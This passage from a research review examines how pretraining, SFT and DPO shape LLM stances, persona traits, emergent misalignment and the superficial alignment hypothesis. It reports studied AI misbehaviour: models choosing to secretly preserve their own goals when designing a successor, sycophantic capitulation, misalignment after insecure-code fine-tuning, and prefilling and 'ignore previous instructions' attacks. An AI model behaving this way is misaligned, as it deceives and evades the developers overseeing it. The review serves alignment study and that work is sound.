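Stances in the training text correlated with the model's stances at 0.91 or higher for every Olmo 3 stage. But the pretraining, SFT and DPO texts all leaned the same way on each issue, so the correlations don't show which stage's text was responsible. For Olmo 3, SFT seems to have strengthened a lean that was already there. SFT on data with different stances, such as WildChat's neutral answers, can quickly change the model's stances.

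### When preference data changes stances

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO, SimPO (a DPO variant that needs no reference model) and PPO (an older reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model). They conclude that this training caused "minimal to no" drift, which they attribute to the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets rarely taking different positions.

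To test that explanation, they built 9,453 pairs of responses, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They made two versions of the data, one with the supporting response as the preferred one and the other with the opposing response preferred. The table shows results for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

| Method | Topic | UltraFeedback: change in support | Constructed pairs, support preferred: change in support | Constructed pairs, opposition preferred: change in opposition |
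|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Abortion | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| | Immigration | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| | Climate action | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| SimPO | Abortion | +0.11 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| | Immigration | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| | Climate action | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| PPO | Abortion | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| | Immigration | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| | Climate action | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

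The explanation fits the DPO results well. DPO hardly changed support when the paired responses differed little in stance, and changed it greatly when they differed clearly. On abortion, the share of opposing answers rose by 0.90, a nearly complete reversal, although Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO moves a model only partway when the preferred stance conflicts with what SFT taught. There were also exceptions in the other direction, such as racism, where preferring supportive responses did not make the model more supportive.

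The other two methods fit the explanation less well. UltraFeedback moved support for climate action by 0.27 with SimPO and 0.20 with PPO, at least as much as the constructed pairs did. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 that the team counts as a real effect of SFT on Alpaca, so "minimal" fairly describes the DPO results but not the whole table. The comparison between methods is also uncertain because DPO used a learning rate 20 times as high as the other two. The results for models trained on Alpaca are harder to use because the paper lists identical drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, probably by mistake.

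*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how SFT and DPO differ. The researchers used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and trained 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures from 0% to 100% Democratic answers. The agreement score, which is the share of a copy's partisan answers that match the Democratic majority, ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

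A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture brought every copy back to about 0.5. DPO on an even mixture left each copy close to where it started, and undoing a strong lean required a clear majority of pairs that favored the other side. The two methods probably differ because SFT trains a model to match the proportions in the data, while opposing preference pairs largely cancel out.

Two models can have equally neutral agreement scores but differ greatly in how easily a user can change their answers, depending on their earlier training. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore previous instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among two-stage models that ended up neutral, those that had been neutral all along switched on 58% of the relevant questions, while those that had started out clearly partisan switched on only 5–7%.

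Models can also pick up political stances from data that contains no opinions. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on a partisan teacher model's answers to mathematics and other tasks, the smaller models shifted toward the teacher's side. A developer who removes political questions from the SFT data may still pass on the politics of the model that wrote the answers.

### Did DPO suppress harmful traits?

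In Olmo 3 7B, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that post-training weakened the effects of persona vectors mainly during DPO. SFT weakened the effect of only the impolite vector, which makes sense because SFT examples are usually courteous. DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors, and RLVR changed little. The DPO result appears to conflict with the finding that DPO on common preference data does not change stances.

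The contrast between preferred and rejected responses may explain the difference. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026), which followed Olmo 3's recipe for its own models, reports 26,000 safety examples among 270,000 preference pairs. If the preferred responses in these examples are consistently less harmful than the rejected ones, they all push the model in one direction, like the constructed pairs in *Value Drifts*. The pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF have no such consistent direction on immigration or abortion.

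Nobody has tested this by removing the safety pairs and repeating DPO, and one result counts against it. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32B Instruct model's average safety score fell from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO, though the 7B model may differ.

The studies also measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues looked at the answers a model gives without steering. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that DPO suppresses a trait, they mean that the same steering changes the model's answers less after DPO. A model that has become more certain of its answers in general would also be harder to steer, whatever its character. Sycophancy is a good reason for caution, because Olmo 3 7B became harder to steer toward it at DPO, the stage at which its rate of giving in to bare challenges more than doubled.

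The two findings are compatible because DPO can change a model's values when the responses in its preference pairs express different values, which they mostly don't in common datasets. It remains unclear whether DPO made Olmo 3 less inclined to be cruel or only harder to steer toward cruelty.

### Portraying a trait and having it

Moskvoretskii and colleagues define a persona as a "behavioral disposition" and conclude that pretraining "sets the persona", with post-training only adjusting how strongly it is expressed. Their experiments support the weaker claim that pretraining gives the model the ability to portray that disposition.

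Novels, films and news reports contain many cruel people, so a model that predicts such text well has to predict what a cruel person would do next, just as a novelist does when writing a convincing murderer. The extraction method uses this ability by telling the model that Alex is malicious and recording what happens as the model plays that role.

Subtracting the activations for kind Alex from those for cruel Alex gives an evil vector, and reversing the subtraction gives a kindness vector of the same length from the same text. If the evil vector were evidence that the model is disposed to cruelty, the kindness vector would have to be evidence that it is disposed to kindness.

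A model's unsteered behavior is better evidence of its disposition than its steered behavior. Without steering, the finished Olmo 3 base model scored about 1.6 out of 100 for evil, averaged over three kinds of prompt. Steering with the standard evil vector raised the score by 12.8 points. The model could produce cruel text, but it rarely did so on neutral prompts without steering.

For other traits too, an internal representation doesn't establish how a model will behave. A sycophancy vector exists early in pretraining, but across the 29 lineages Huang and Cai compared, the released model's pattern of yielding took shape mostly in post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for five kinds of moral content in all seven base models tested, but this doesn't show whether those models would act morally.

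Tice and colleagues came closer to measuring a disposition. They trained 6.9B models from scratch and gave them scenarios in which an AI assistant chooses between two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% for a model trained with added stories and articles about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of its training text. After both models went through the same SFT and DPO and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the first and 9% for the second.

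A third model was trained on added text about AIs behaving badly. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, only slightly more than the ordinary model. After post-training, it did so less often than the ordinary model. More practice at predicting bad behavior therefore did not reliably make the model more inclined toward it. These results are multiple-choice answers about what an assistant would do, not actions, but they concern the character that users meet.

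Developers may not need to intervene as soon as the vectors form. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their text only in the last 10% of base-model training, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues recommend intervening in pretraining, especially its earliest stages. Later training can also undo such work. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught models compassion for animals in mid-training and then fine-tuned them on other data. On English questions about animal compassion, models fine-tuned on coding data scored 32 points higher than those fine-tuned on general helpfulness data.

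The ability to portray a cruel character still matters for safety, because later training can turn it into a tendency to act like one. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite work that traces this to persona features inside the model. An evil vector that appears early in training is therefore a reason to check the effects of fine-tuning, even if the base model almost never writes anything cruel on its own.

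## Do these behaviors form gradually or in sudden jumps?

If a behavior changes gradually, developers can measure it at a few checkpoints, extend the trend and act before it reaches a bad level. A sudden change may happen between two tests, without that warning. However, steady growth can look like a jump if researchers save few checkpoints or score every answer as either right or wrong.

Most of the behaviors studied so far seem to grow gradually, though often very early in training. In some fine-tuning runs, a behavior appears only after a delay, but then develops fairly quickly. One recent study of pretraining found large models switching back and forth between two ways of answering, which fits neither pattern.

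### What counts as a jump

A change counts as a jump if the behavior is flat over several checkpoints, changes within one or two intervals, and then stays at its new level. Whether a change meets this standard depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Pythia 1B's early rise in social bias spans about eleven checkpoints, so it is clearly gradual. With SmolLM3's much wider spacing, the whole rise would fit between the untrained model and the next checkpoint.

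The change should also appear in a continuous measure, such as the probability of each answer, and it should recur when researchers retrain the model with a different random seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show why a single run isn't enough. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into two distinct groups, depending on whether they had learned the general method. The share of successful runs grew fairly steadily with model size, but a researcher with one run per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seed. The split remained when the team measured a continuous loss instead of scoring exact answers. They compared model sizes, not points in training, but averaging over seeds could also hide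 jumps during training, because runs that jump at different steps average out to a gradual rise.

van der Wal and colleagues found an early change in gender bias that holds up fairly well across seeds. Between about steps 100 and 1,000, as their models began to learn grammatical gender agreement, the models shifted suddenly to a strong preference for words that identify men. CrowS-Pairs gender scores rose at around the same time, but less sharply. The sharper result comes from a test that counts how often the male word is the more probable one. A small shift in probability, if it affected all the sentences, could flip most of them at once.

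Even a jump that meets all three requirements may have an outside cause, such as a change in the training data. Capitulation in Olmo 3 7B rose within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when Ai2 introduced instruction data. This is good evidence that the model learned quickly from new text, but not that a model can change suddenly while its data stays the same. A sudden change without new data would be more worrying because a developer couldn't predict it from the training schedule.

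### How a measure can create a jump

The usual test for memorization requires a model to reproduce 32 tokens exactly. If each token is correct with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{all 32 correct}) = p^{32}.$$

| Accuracy per token | Expected errors in 32 tokens | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 1.6 | 19% |
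| 99% | 0.3 | 72% |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% removes only about 1.3 errors per passage, but it almost quadruples the chance of an exact match. A graph of exact matches would therefore rise sharply even if the model were improving steadily.

Real errors cluster in the harder passages instead of occurring independently, so at low accuracy more passages are recited exactly than the formula predicts. But the general shape should still hold. It fits the 1B Pythia model, which could predict most tokens in memorized passages long before it could recite many of those passages exactly. Steady learning would produce this late rise in exact recitation.

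This arithmetic was central to a 2023 debate about "emergent abilities", which researchers had reported in large models but not in smaller ones of the same family. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the choice of metric. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave credit only if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability.

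GPT-3 models' ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to jump with model size when researchers counted only exactly correct answers, but it improved smoothly when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models got some sums right, but too few for a small test to detect. They could also make "emergent abilities" appear in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

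Later work found cases that this argument doesn't explain. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, including the MMLU exam, they stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The MMLU results followed the same pattern when the team measured the probability of the correct answer. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a few other tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where scores jump even under continuous metrics.

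The MMLU scores, though, climbed gradually once they were above chance, so the result is a late start rather than a jump. This is still a problem for a developer who wants a warning, because extending the flat part of the curve would have predicted no improvement.

### Pythia's change after step 65,000

In their 2023 paper on Pythia, Biderman and colleagues reported a "phase change" in how term frequency affects accuracy. They gave the models trivia questions and arithmetic problems such as "What is 24 times 13?". For each checkpoint, they counted how often the first number in the problem, or the names in the trivia question, had appeared in the training text so far. After step 65,000, or 45% of the run, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters were more accurate on questions with more common terms. The researchers found no such correlation at earlier checkpoints, and little in smaller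 models.

New data can't explain the change, since Pythia's training data mix stayed the same throughout. But it's doubtful that the change was sudden, because the trivia test requires an exact answer and the sums are also scored as right or wrong. While a model gets almost everything wrong, its accuracy can't depend much on word frequency or anything else. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters never got far past this stage on the sums, even with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt.

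For multiplication, Biderman and colleagues also compared accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth, and found that the gap widened over training. That seems more like a late start followed by growth. Checking whether it starts at the same point in training with other seeds would require expensive new runs, because the extra Pythia seeds only cover models up to 410 million parameters.

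### Mode-hopping in Olmo 3 and Apertus

The best evidence for sudden changes on a constant data mix comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) and Apertus (8B and 70B), leaving out mid-training and long-context training, so all the checkpoints come from training on randomly shuffled text from the same mix.

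The suite has six tests. In each one, a model that follows a shallow pattern gives a different answer from a model that works out the problem.

| Test | Prompt | Shallow response | Response that generalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | texts with swapped labels, such as praise marked "Negative" | use the normal label | use the swapped label |
| Repetitive answers | solved problems that all have the same answer | repeat that answer | solve the new problem |
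| Successive answers | solved problems with answers 1, 2, 3 and so on | give the next number | solve the new problem |
| Truthy answers | claims that are obviously true or obviously false | judge whether a new claim sounds true | judge whether it is true |
| Intuitive answers | a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer | give the tempting answer | work it out |
| Persona questions | 90 to 102 unremarkable facts about a historical figure | treat the facts as unconnected | identify the person and answer new questions about them |

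Wen and colleagues found that the models repeatedly switched between the two kinds of response, a pattern they call mode-hopping. The most dramatic example is from the successive-answer test, where the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers count up from 1 to 32, followed by a new sum such as 68 − 62. The model answers 33 if it continues the count and 6 if it does the subtraction. Olmo 3 32B got 81% of the sums right at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. The fall and recovery took about 40 billion tokens, less than 1% of pretraining. The test has 494 sums, so sampling error on a score of 81% is only about 3.5 points either way.

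The truth test bears most directly on safety. The examples in the prompt are easy, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, but the test claims are either surprising truths (a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year) or common misconceptions (frogs are reptiles). In this test too, the models switched between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true.

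This doesn't contradict the gradual growth of the truth signal in Pythia. The true claims in the easy examples also sound true, so the prompt doesn't establish whether the model should answer by truth or by plausibility. A model could represent the truth of a claim at every checkpoint and still sometimes answer by plausibility. The repetitive and successive tests are ambiguous in the same way. The flipped-answer test is unambiguous because only the swapped labels fit its examples, and the models switched in that test too.

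#### Could it be noise?

Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations for the switching. Scores on ten common datasets were stable over the same checkpoints, so the models hadn't become generally worse. Most of the tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so formatting errors can't explain the switching in those tests. The switching also remained when they plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the shallow one, so the 2023 argument about metrics doesn't explain it.

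The researchers also tested whether the answers switched only because the optimizer was making the weights fluctuate. They took an Olmo 3 32B checkpoint, restored its optimizer state and trained it for one more step on random pretraining data. Even with a very large learning rate, the answers barely changed. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the switching but didn't remove it.

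The one-step test is not decisive, because many steps separate two checkpoints that are 20 billion tokens apart, and small changes in one direction can add up. Averaging helped somewhat, so some of the switching may still be movement around a stable average.

The persona results also call for some caution. Olmo 3 32B could name Hitler from the facts roughly 90% of the time at 2 trillion tokens and beyond, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. Each person has only five test questions, so each question is worth up to 20 points.

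#### Larger models and the capacity explanation

Larger models gave the generalizing answer more often, but they still switched between it and the shallow answer on harder tests. On some easier tests, the smaller models hardly switched because they almost always gave the shallow answer. For example, Olmo 3 7B gave the generalizing answer near 0% of the time on the letter-counting version of the repetitive test throughout pretraining. The larger models had no advantage when compared at equal training compute instead of equal tokens.

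Wen and colleagues propose that limited capacity is the cause. A model learns shallow patterns early, and the more general circuits it learns later have to compete with them for that capacity. The text in each stretch of training may then determine which of the two dominates.

To test whether the data matters, the researchers continued training an Olmo 3 32B checkpoint on three selections of pretraining text. Random text produced the usual switching on the successive-answer test. Text from stretches that had favored pattern matching in the original run kept the model following the pattern, and text from stretches that had favored generalization kept it giving correct answers. This is decent evidence that the data matters, but the experiment was small and used the same test that the researchers had used to select the text. It also doesn't show that competition for capacity is the reason.

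If this explanation is right, the distinction between a constant mix and a change of data is less clear than it first appears. Two random samples of 20 billion tokens from the same mix are nearly identical on average, but their small differences could be enough to trigger a change in the model's behavior.

The results so far mostly suggest that models switch behavior separately on each kind of question, rather than on all of them together as the name "mode-hopping" implies. A checkpoint that followed the swapped labels on one dataset often failed to do so on another. Scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on sentiment and topic labels were almost unrelated. The correlations were higher in larger models and strong between paraphrases of the same dataset.

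The choice of checkpoint can affect safety after post-training. Wen and colleagues picked two Olmo 3 32B checkpoints, at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, because the first did consistently better on their suite. They fine-tuned both on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tested them with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%. Nearby checkpoints, and the final ones from pretraining and mid-training, did no better than the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens.

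The biggest gap in the study is the lack of repeated training runs. Its four random seeds only change which examples appear in the prompt. Switching occurred in both model families, so it probably isn't specific to Olmo 3, but nobody knows whether a second run of Olmo 3 32B would also collapse at 2.19 trillion tokens. It probably wouldn't if the order of the training data caused the collapse.

### When emergent misalignment appears during fine-tuning

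Fine-tuning runs are short enough that researchers can save checkpoints every few steps. When studying emergent misalignment, they can use these checkpoints to see whether broad misbehavior grows while the model is learning the narrow skill it is trained on, or only afterward.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models (4 to 671 billion parameters) on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little. For the open models, they used two seeds and saved about eight checkpoints over roughly 40 steps.

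To measure misalignment, the researchers had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times. Given an opening about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10, and the researchers called a model misaligned if its insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than its secure-code copy.

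GPT-4o became misaligned, as it had in the original 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. Of the 12 open models, only two became misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Three became misaligned with one seed, and seven with neither. That leaves seven runs in which the researchers could date the onset.

| Model | Run | Last step before misalignment (of 40) | Share of the coding task learned by then |
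|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | second seed | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | second seed | 36 | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | second seed | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | second seed | 32 | 100.0% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes late in training and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping early. Misalignment appeared after the models had learned most of the task, but this was not always late in the training run. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after a fifth of its steps because it learned to write insecure code almost immediately.

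The measured onset also depends on a significance test, which can make a gradual change look sudden. If the gap between the two copies grew steadily from the first step, it would become significant only once it was large enough to detect with 720 completions, and a test with more completions would detect it earlier. In one of the DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, however, the average gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply, so the delay in that run seems to be real.

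The delay disappeared when the training data was closer to the test. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. On average, they became misaligned after learning only 38.6% of the task, and stopping early never preserved 90% of the task learning. Bad medical advice and many of the test sentences are both about harming people, so learning the task is partly the same as failing the test.

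Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found gradual growth in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They compared training loss with alignment scores for several models and datasets, and in most cases misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss fell. If the relationship were exactly logarithmic, each halving of the loss would add the same amount of misalignment, with no threshold. Their main example, Qwen2.5-32B trained on risky financial advice, resembles the medical case. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that had learned the task equally well and was clearly less misaligned. Because they measured misalignment against loss rather than time, it could still appear to jump on a graph of training steps if the loss dropped quickly.

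An earlier study had described a much sharper change. According to Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a minimal adapter, which adds a single direction to a model's weights, and found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior. One sign of such a transition is an abrupt turn in the path of the adapter's weights. Following Turner and colleagues, Rao and colleagues measured it by comparing the weights $v_t$ at step $t$ with those five steps earlier and later:

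$$\cos(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t)$$

The value is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they turn back the way they came. Rao and colleagues saw a spike in this value at about step 200 when they trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. But misalignment didn't change with it, and later phases of training had many peaks, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. Their comparison is flawed because the spike came from the minimal adapter and the misalignment scores came from a larger one. Still, a turn in the weights' path doesn't look like a reliable sign that behavior has changed.

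Rao and colleagues also found a jump that was mostly an artifact of the data. When they switched a misaligned model to training on good financial advice, it seemed to recover within 40 examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared after the team matched their lengths.

Wen and colleagues applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to many of their pretraining checkpoints. Some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over pretraining. A result from one checkpoint may therefore not hold for another from the same run.

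### Which pattern fits which change

| Change | Evidence for a jump | Main weakness | Most likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias on CrowS-Pairs | rises early in all ten seeds | spread over many checkpoints | gradual but early |
| Exact recitation | looks steep on the 32-token test | token accuracy can rise steadily | gradual, exaggerated by the measure |
| Capitulation in Olmo 3 7B | rises within 2,000 steps | new data arrives at the same time | quick response to new data |
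| Word-frequency effect in Pythia | absent before step 65,000 | right-or-wrong scoring, one run per size | late start, then growth |
| Shallow or generalizing answers in Olmo 3 and Apertus | large swings on a constant mix, also in probabilities | no repeated training runs | repeated switching |
| Misalignment from insecure code | follows task learning | both seeds in only two open models | delayed onset in some large models |
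| Misalignment from medical or financial advice | little | grows along with the task | gradual |

Present evidence suggests that truth directions form gradually. The abrupt second phase appeared in a toy model, but Pythia's truth signal rose over most of the training run.

Gradual growth in an average can also hide frequent switching on individual questions. Huang and Cai found that neighboring pretraining checkpoints often yielded to pressure on different questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of each checkpoint of the small Pythia models with those of the finished model. Agreement reached a kappa of about 0.5 by step 1,000, didn't improve until about step 10,000, and then rose until the end of training. These models were still changing their answers long after their average scores had stopped improving much.

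If a behavior switches on and off during training, knowing when it first appeared isn't very informative, because it may be gone at the next checkpoint. Testing several neighboring checkpoints would reveal the switching. A team that tested Olmo 3 32B only at 2.19 trillion tokens would have concluded that the model couldn't resist a simple counting pattern, even though it had resisted it on four out of five sums 20 billion tokens earlier.

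## Is alignment a thin layer added in a short final phase?

In current open recipes, post-training uses less than 1% as much text as the earlier stages. It takes up a larger share of the compute when a model learns to reason at length. Post-training also changes more than the format of the model's answers. Developers can also move safety training into pretraining. In small models, this has made safe behavior harder to remove, but the behavior did not last when an attacker who controlled the weights fine-tuned the model on harmful examples.

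### The hypothesis in 2023

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question in the style of a forum quarrel, an exam paper or a helpful reply. On this view, alignment mostly teaches the model to choose the helpful reply.

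If alignment is a thin layer, a few examples should be enough to add it. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, or about 750,000 tokens, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

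People preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of comparisons and preferred the model's answer or called a tie in the other 43%, which was a strong result for so little training. The evidence on safety was much weaker. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent.

A later test suggests that training on the LIMA examples can even make a model less safe. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 2 7B base model with a version trained on the LIMA data. On AdvBench requests, the base model's answers had an average harm score of 3.84, compared with 4.63 for the LIMA-trained version and 1.00 for Meta's own chat version. The LIMA training probably made the model better at following instructions,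 including harmful ones.

### Five claims under one name

People now use the hypothesis to mean at least five different things, and any of them can be true while another is false.

| Claim about alignment | A case where it holds but another claim fails |
|---|---|
| It needs little data | A few examples can teach a model who won last week's election, which is new knowledge |
| It changes few weights | A developer can train a small adapter on millions of examples |
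| It teaches format and no new knowledge | Making a rare but existing skill reliable may take weeks of reinforcement learning |
| It takes a short time | A quick fine-tuning run can change every weight in the model |
| It is easy to reverse | Further training can also erase skills that took trillions of tokens to learn |

The hypothesis divides everything a model learns into knowledge and capabilities on one side and format on the other, and safety fits awkwardly into this division. A base model may be able to write both a refusal and the harmful answer. Which one it gives a user depends on its disposition, and it seems odd to call that a format. In the models discussed earlier, post-training created a largely new refusal direction, determined which questions a model gives in on under pressure, and shifted political stances during SFT. These changes required few new facts, but they are what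 safety researchers care about.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) suggests a more useful division between elicitation, which makes behavior the model can already produce more likely, and creation, which extends what it can produce. The type of training doesn't determine which one happens. SFT on very good demonstrations may teach behavior the model would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify behavior it could already produce.

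### Do more examples keep helping?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA's evidence came from chat, where style counts for a lot. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. They then scored the models on standard benchmarks. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

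$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. A curve like this can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but over the range they tested, a small set of examples didn't exhaust the gains.

They also used GPT-4o to sort the mistakes of fine-tuned Llama 3 models into types. Most of the improvement in formatting came with the first 100 examples, which fits the hypothesis. But errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the number rose to 1,000 and then to the full training set, which the hypothesis doesn't explain well.

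Their most damaging result for LIMA is that a judge can strongly prefer the less accurate model. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first copy got 14.7% of test problems right and the second got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained copy 0.24% of the time. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that a model has the abilities its answers suggest. Preference judgments aren't always this misleading, since the judge favored the more accurate model on the multi-step questions.

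Raghavendra and colleagues also argue that post-training isn't limited to knowledge from pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after the base model's cutoff date and found that a copy already fine-tuned for multi-step reasoning learned and used the new facts better. I find one of their baseline numbers hard to reconcile with the setup.

Before any training on the events, the fine-tuned copy already answered 32% of the direct questions about them, compared with 8% for the base model, although its fine-tuning data contained no new facts. The extra correct answers must have been good guesses or knowledge that the base model had but didn't use, which is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. Raghavendra and colleagues also test a stronger claim than the original, that knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining, whereas Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely".

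### Measuring superficiality by program length

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied that both sides were arguing over undefined words. They propose to measure how much information somebody has to add to a model before it performs a task well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

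$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ using } \theta \ge \delta\}$$

Suppose a base model solves 30% of school mathematics problems. A prompt with a few worked solutions takes 4,000 bits to store and raises the score to 70%. No prompt raises it to 80%, but an adapter of 1 million bits does. The task's complexity is then at most about 4,000 bits for a target of 70% and at most about 1 million bits for 80%. Without the model, a program would be far longer because it would also have to encode how to handle English and arithmetic. In this framework, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model lets short programs solve many tasks that would otherwise be complex.

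The definition lets the team compare arguments that had seemed unrelated. Some researchers had pointed to how few examples a model needs, others to how few weights have to change, and others to how much a prompt can do. Under the definition, examples, weight changes and prompts are all ways of writing a short program. In the experiments, prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training on a few examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

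Programs that contain text are short partly because the model itself compresses the text. A token that the model assigns a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Examples that the model already predicts well therefore add little to the program's length.

For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of about 151 kilobytes brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. This answers part of the objection from 2024. Both sides were right about different targets, since a few examples can produce most of the improvement, while the last few points need far more information.

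#### Random, pretrained and post-trained checkpoints

The team then compared three checkpoints each of SmolLM3 3B and Olmo 3 7B: one with random weights, one from the end of pretraining and one from the end of post-training.

Pretraining made high scores reachable. With random weights, the best program for Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K, and with pretrained weights the best scored 67.6%. On IFEval, which automatically checks whether a response follows instructions about its form, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. But the programs that reached these scores from the pretrained checkpoint were fairly long, at about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) for GSM8K and 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) for IFEval.

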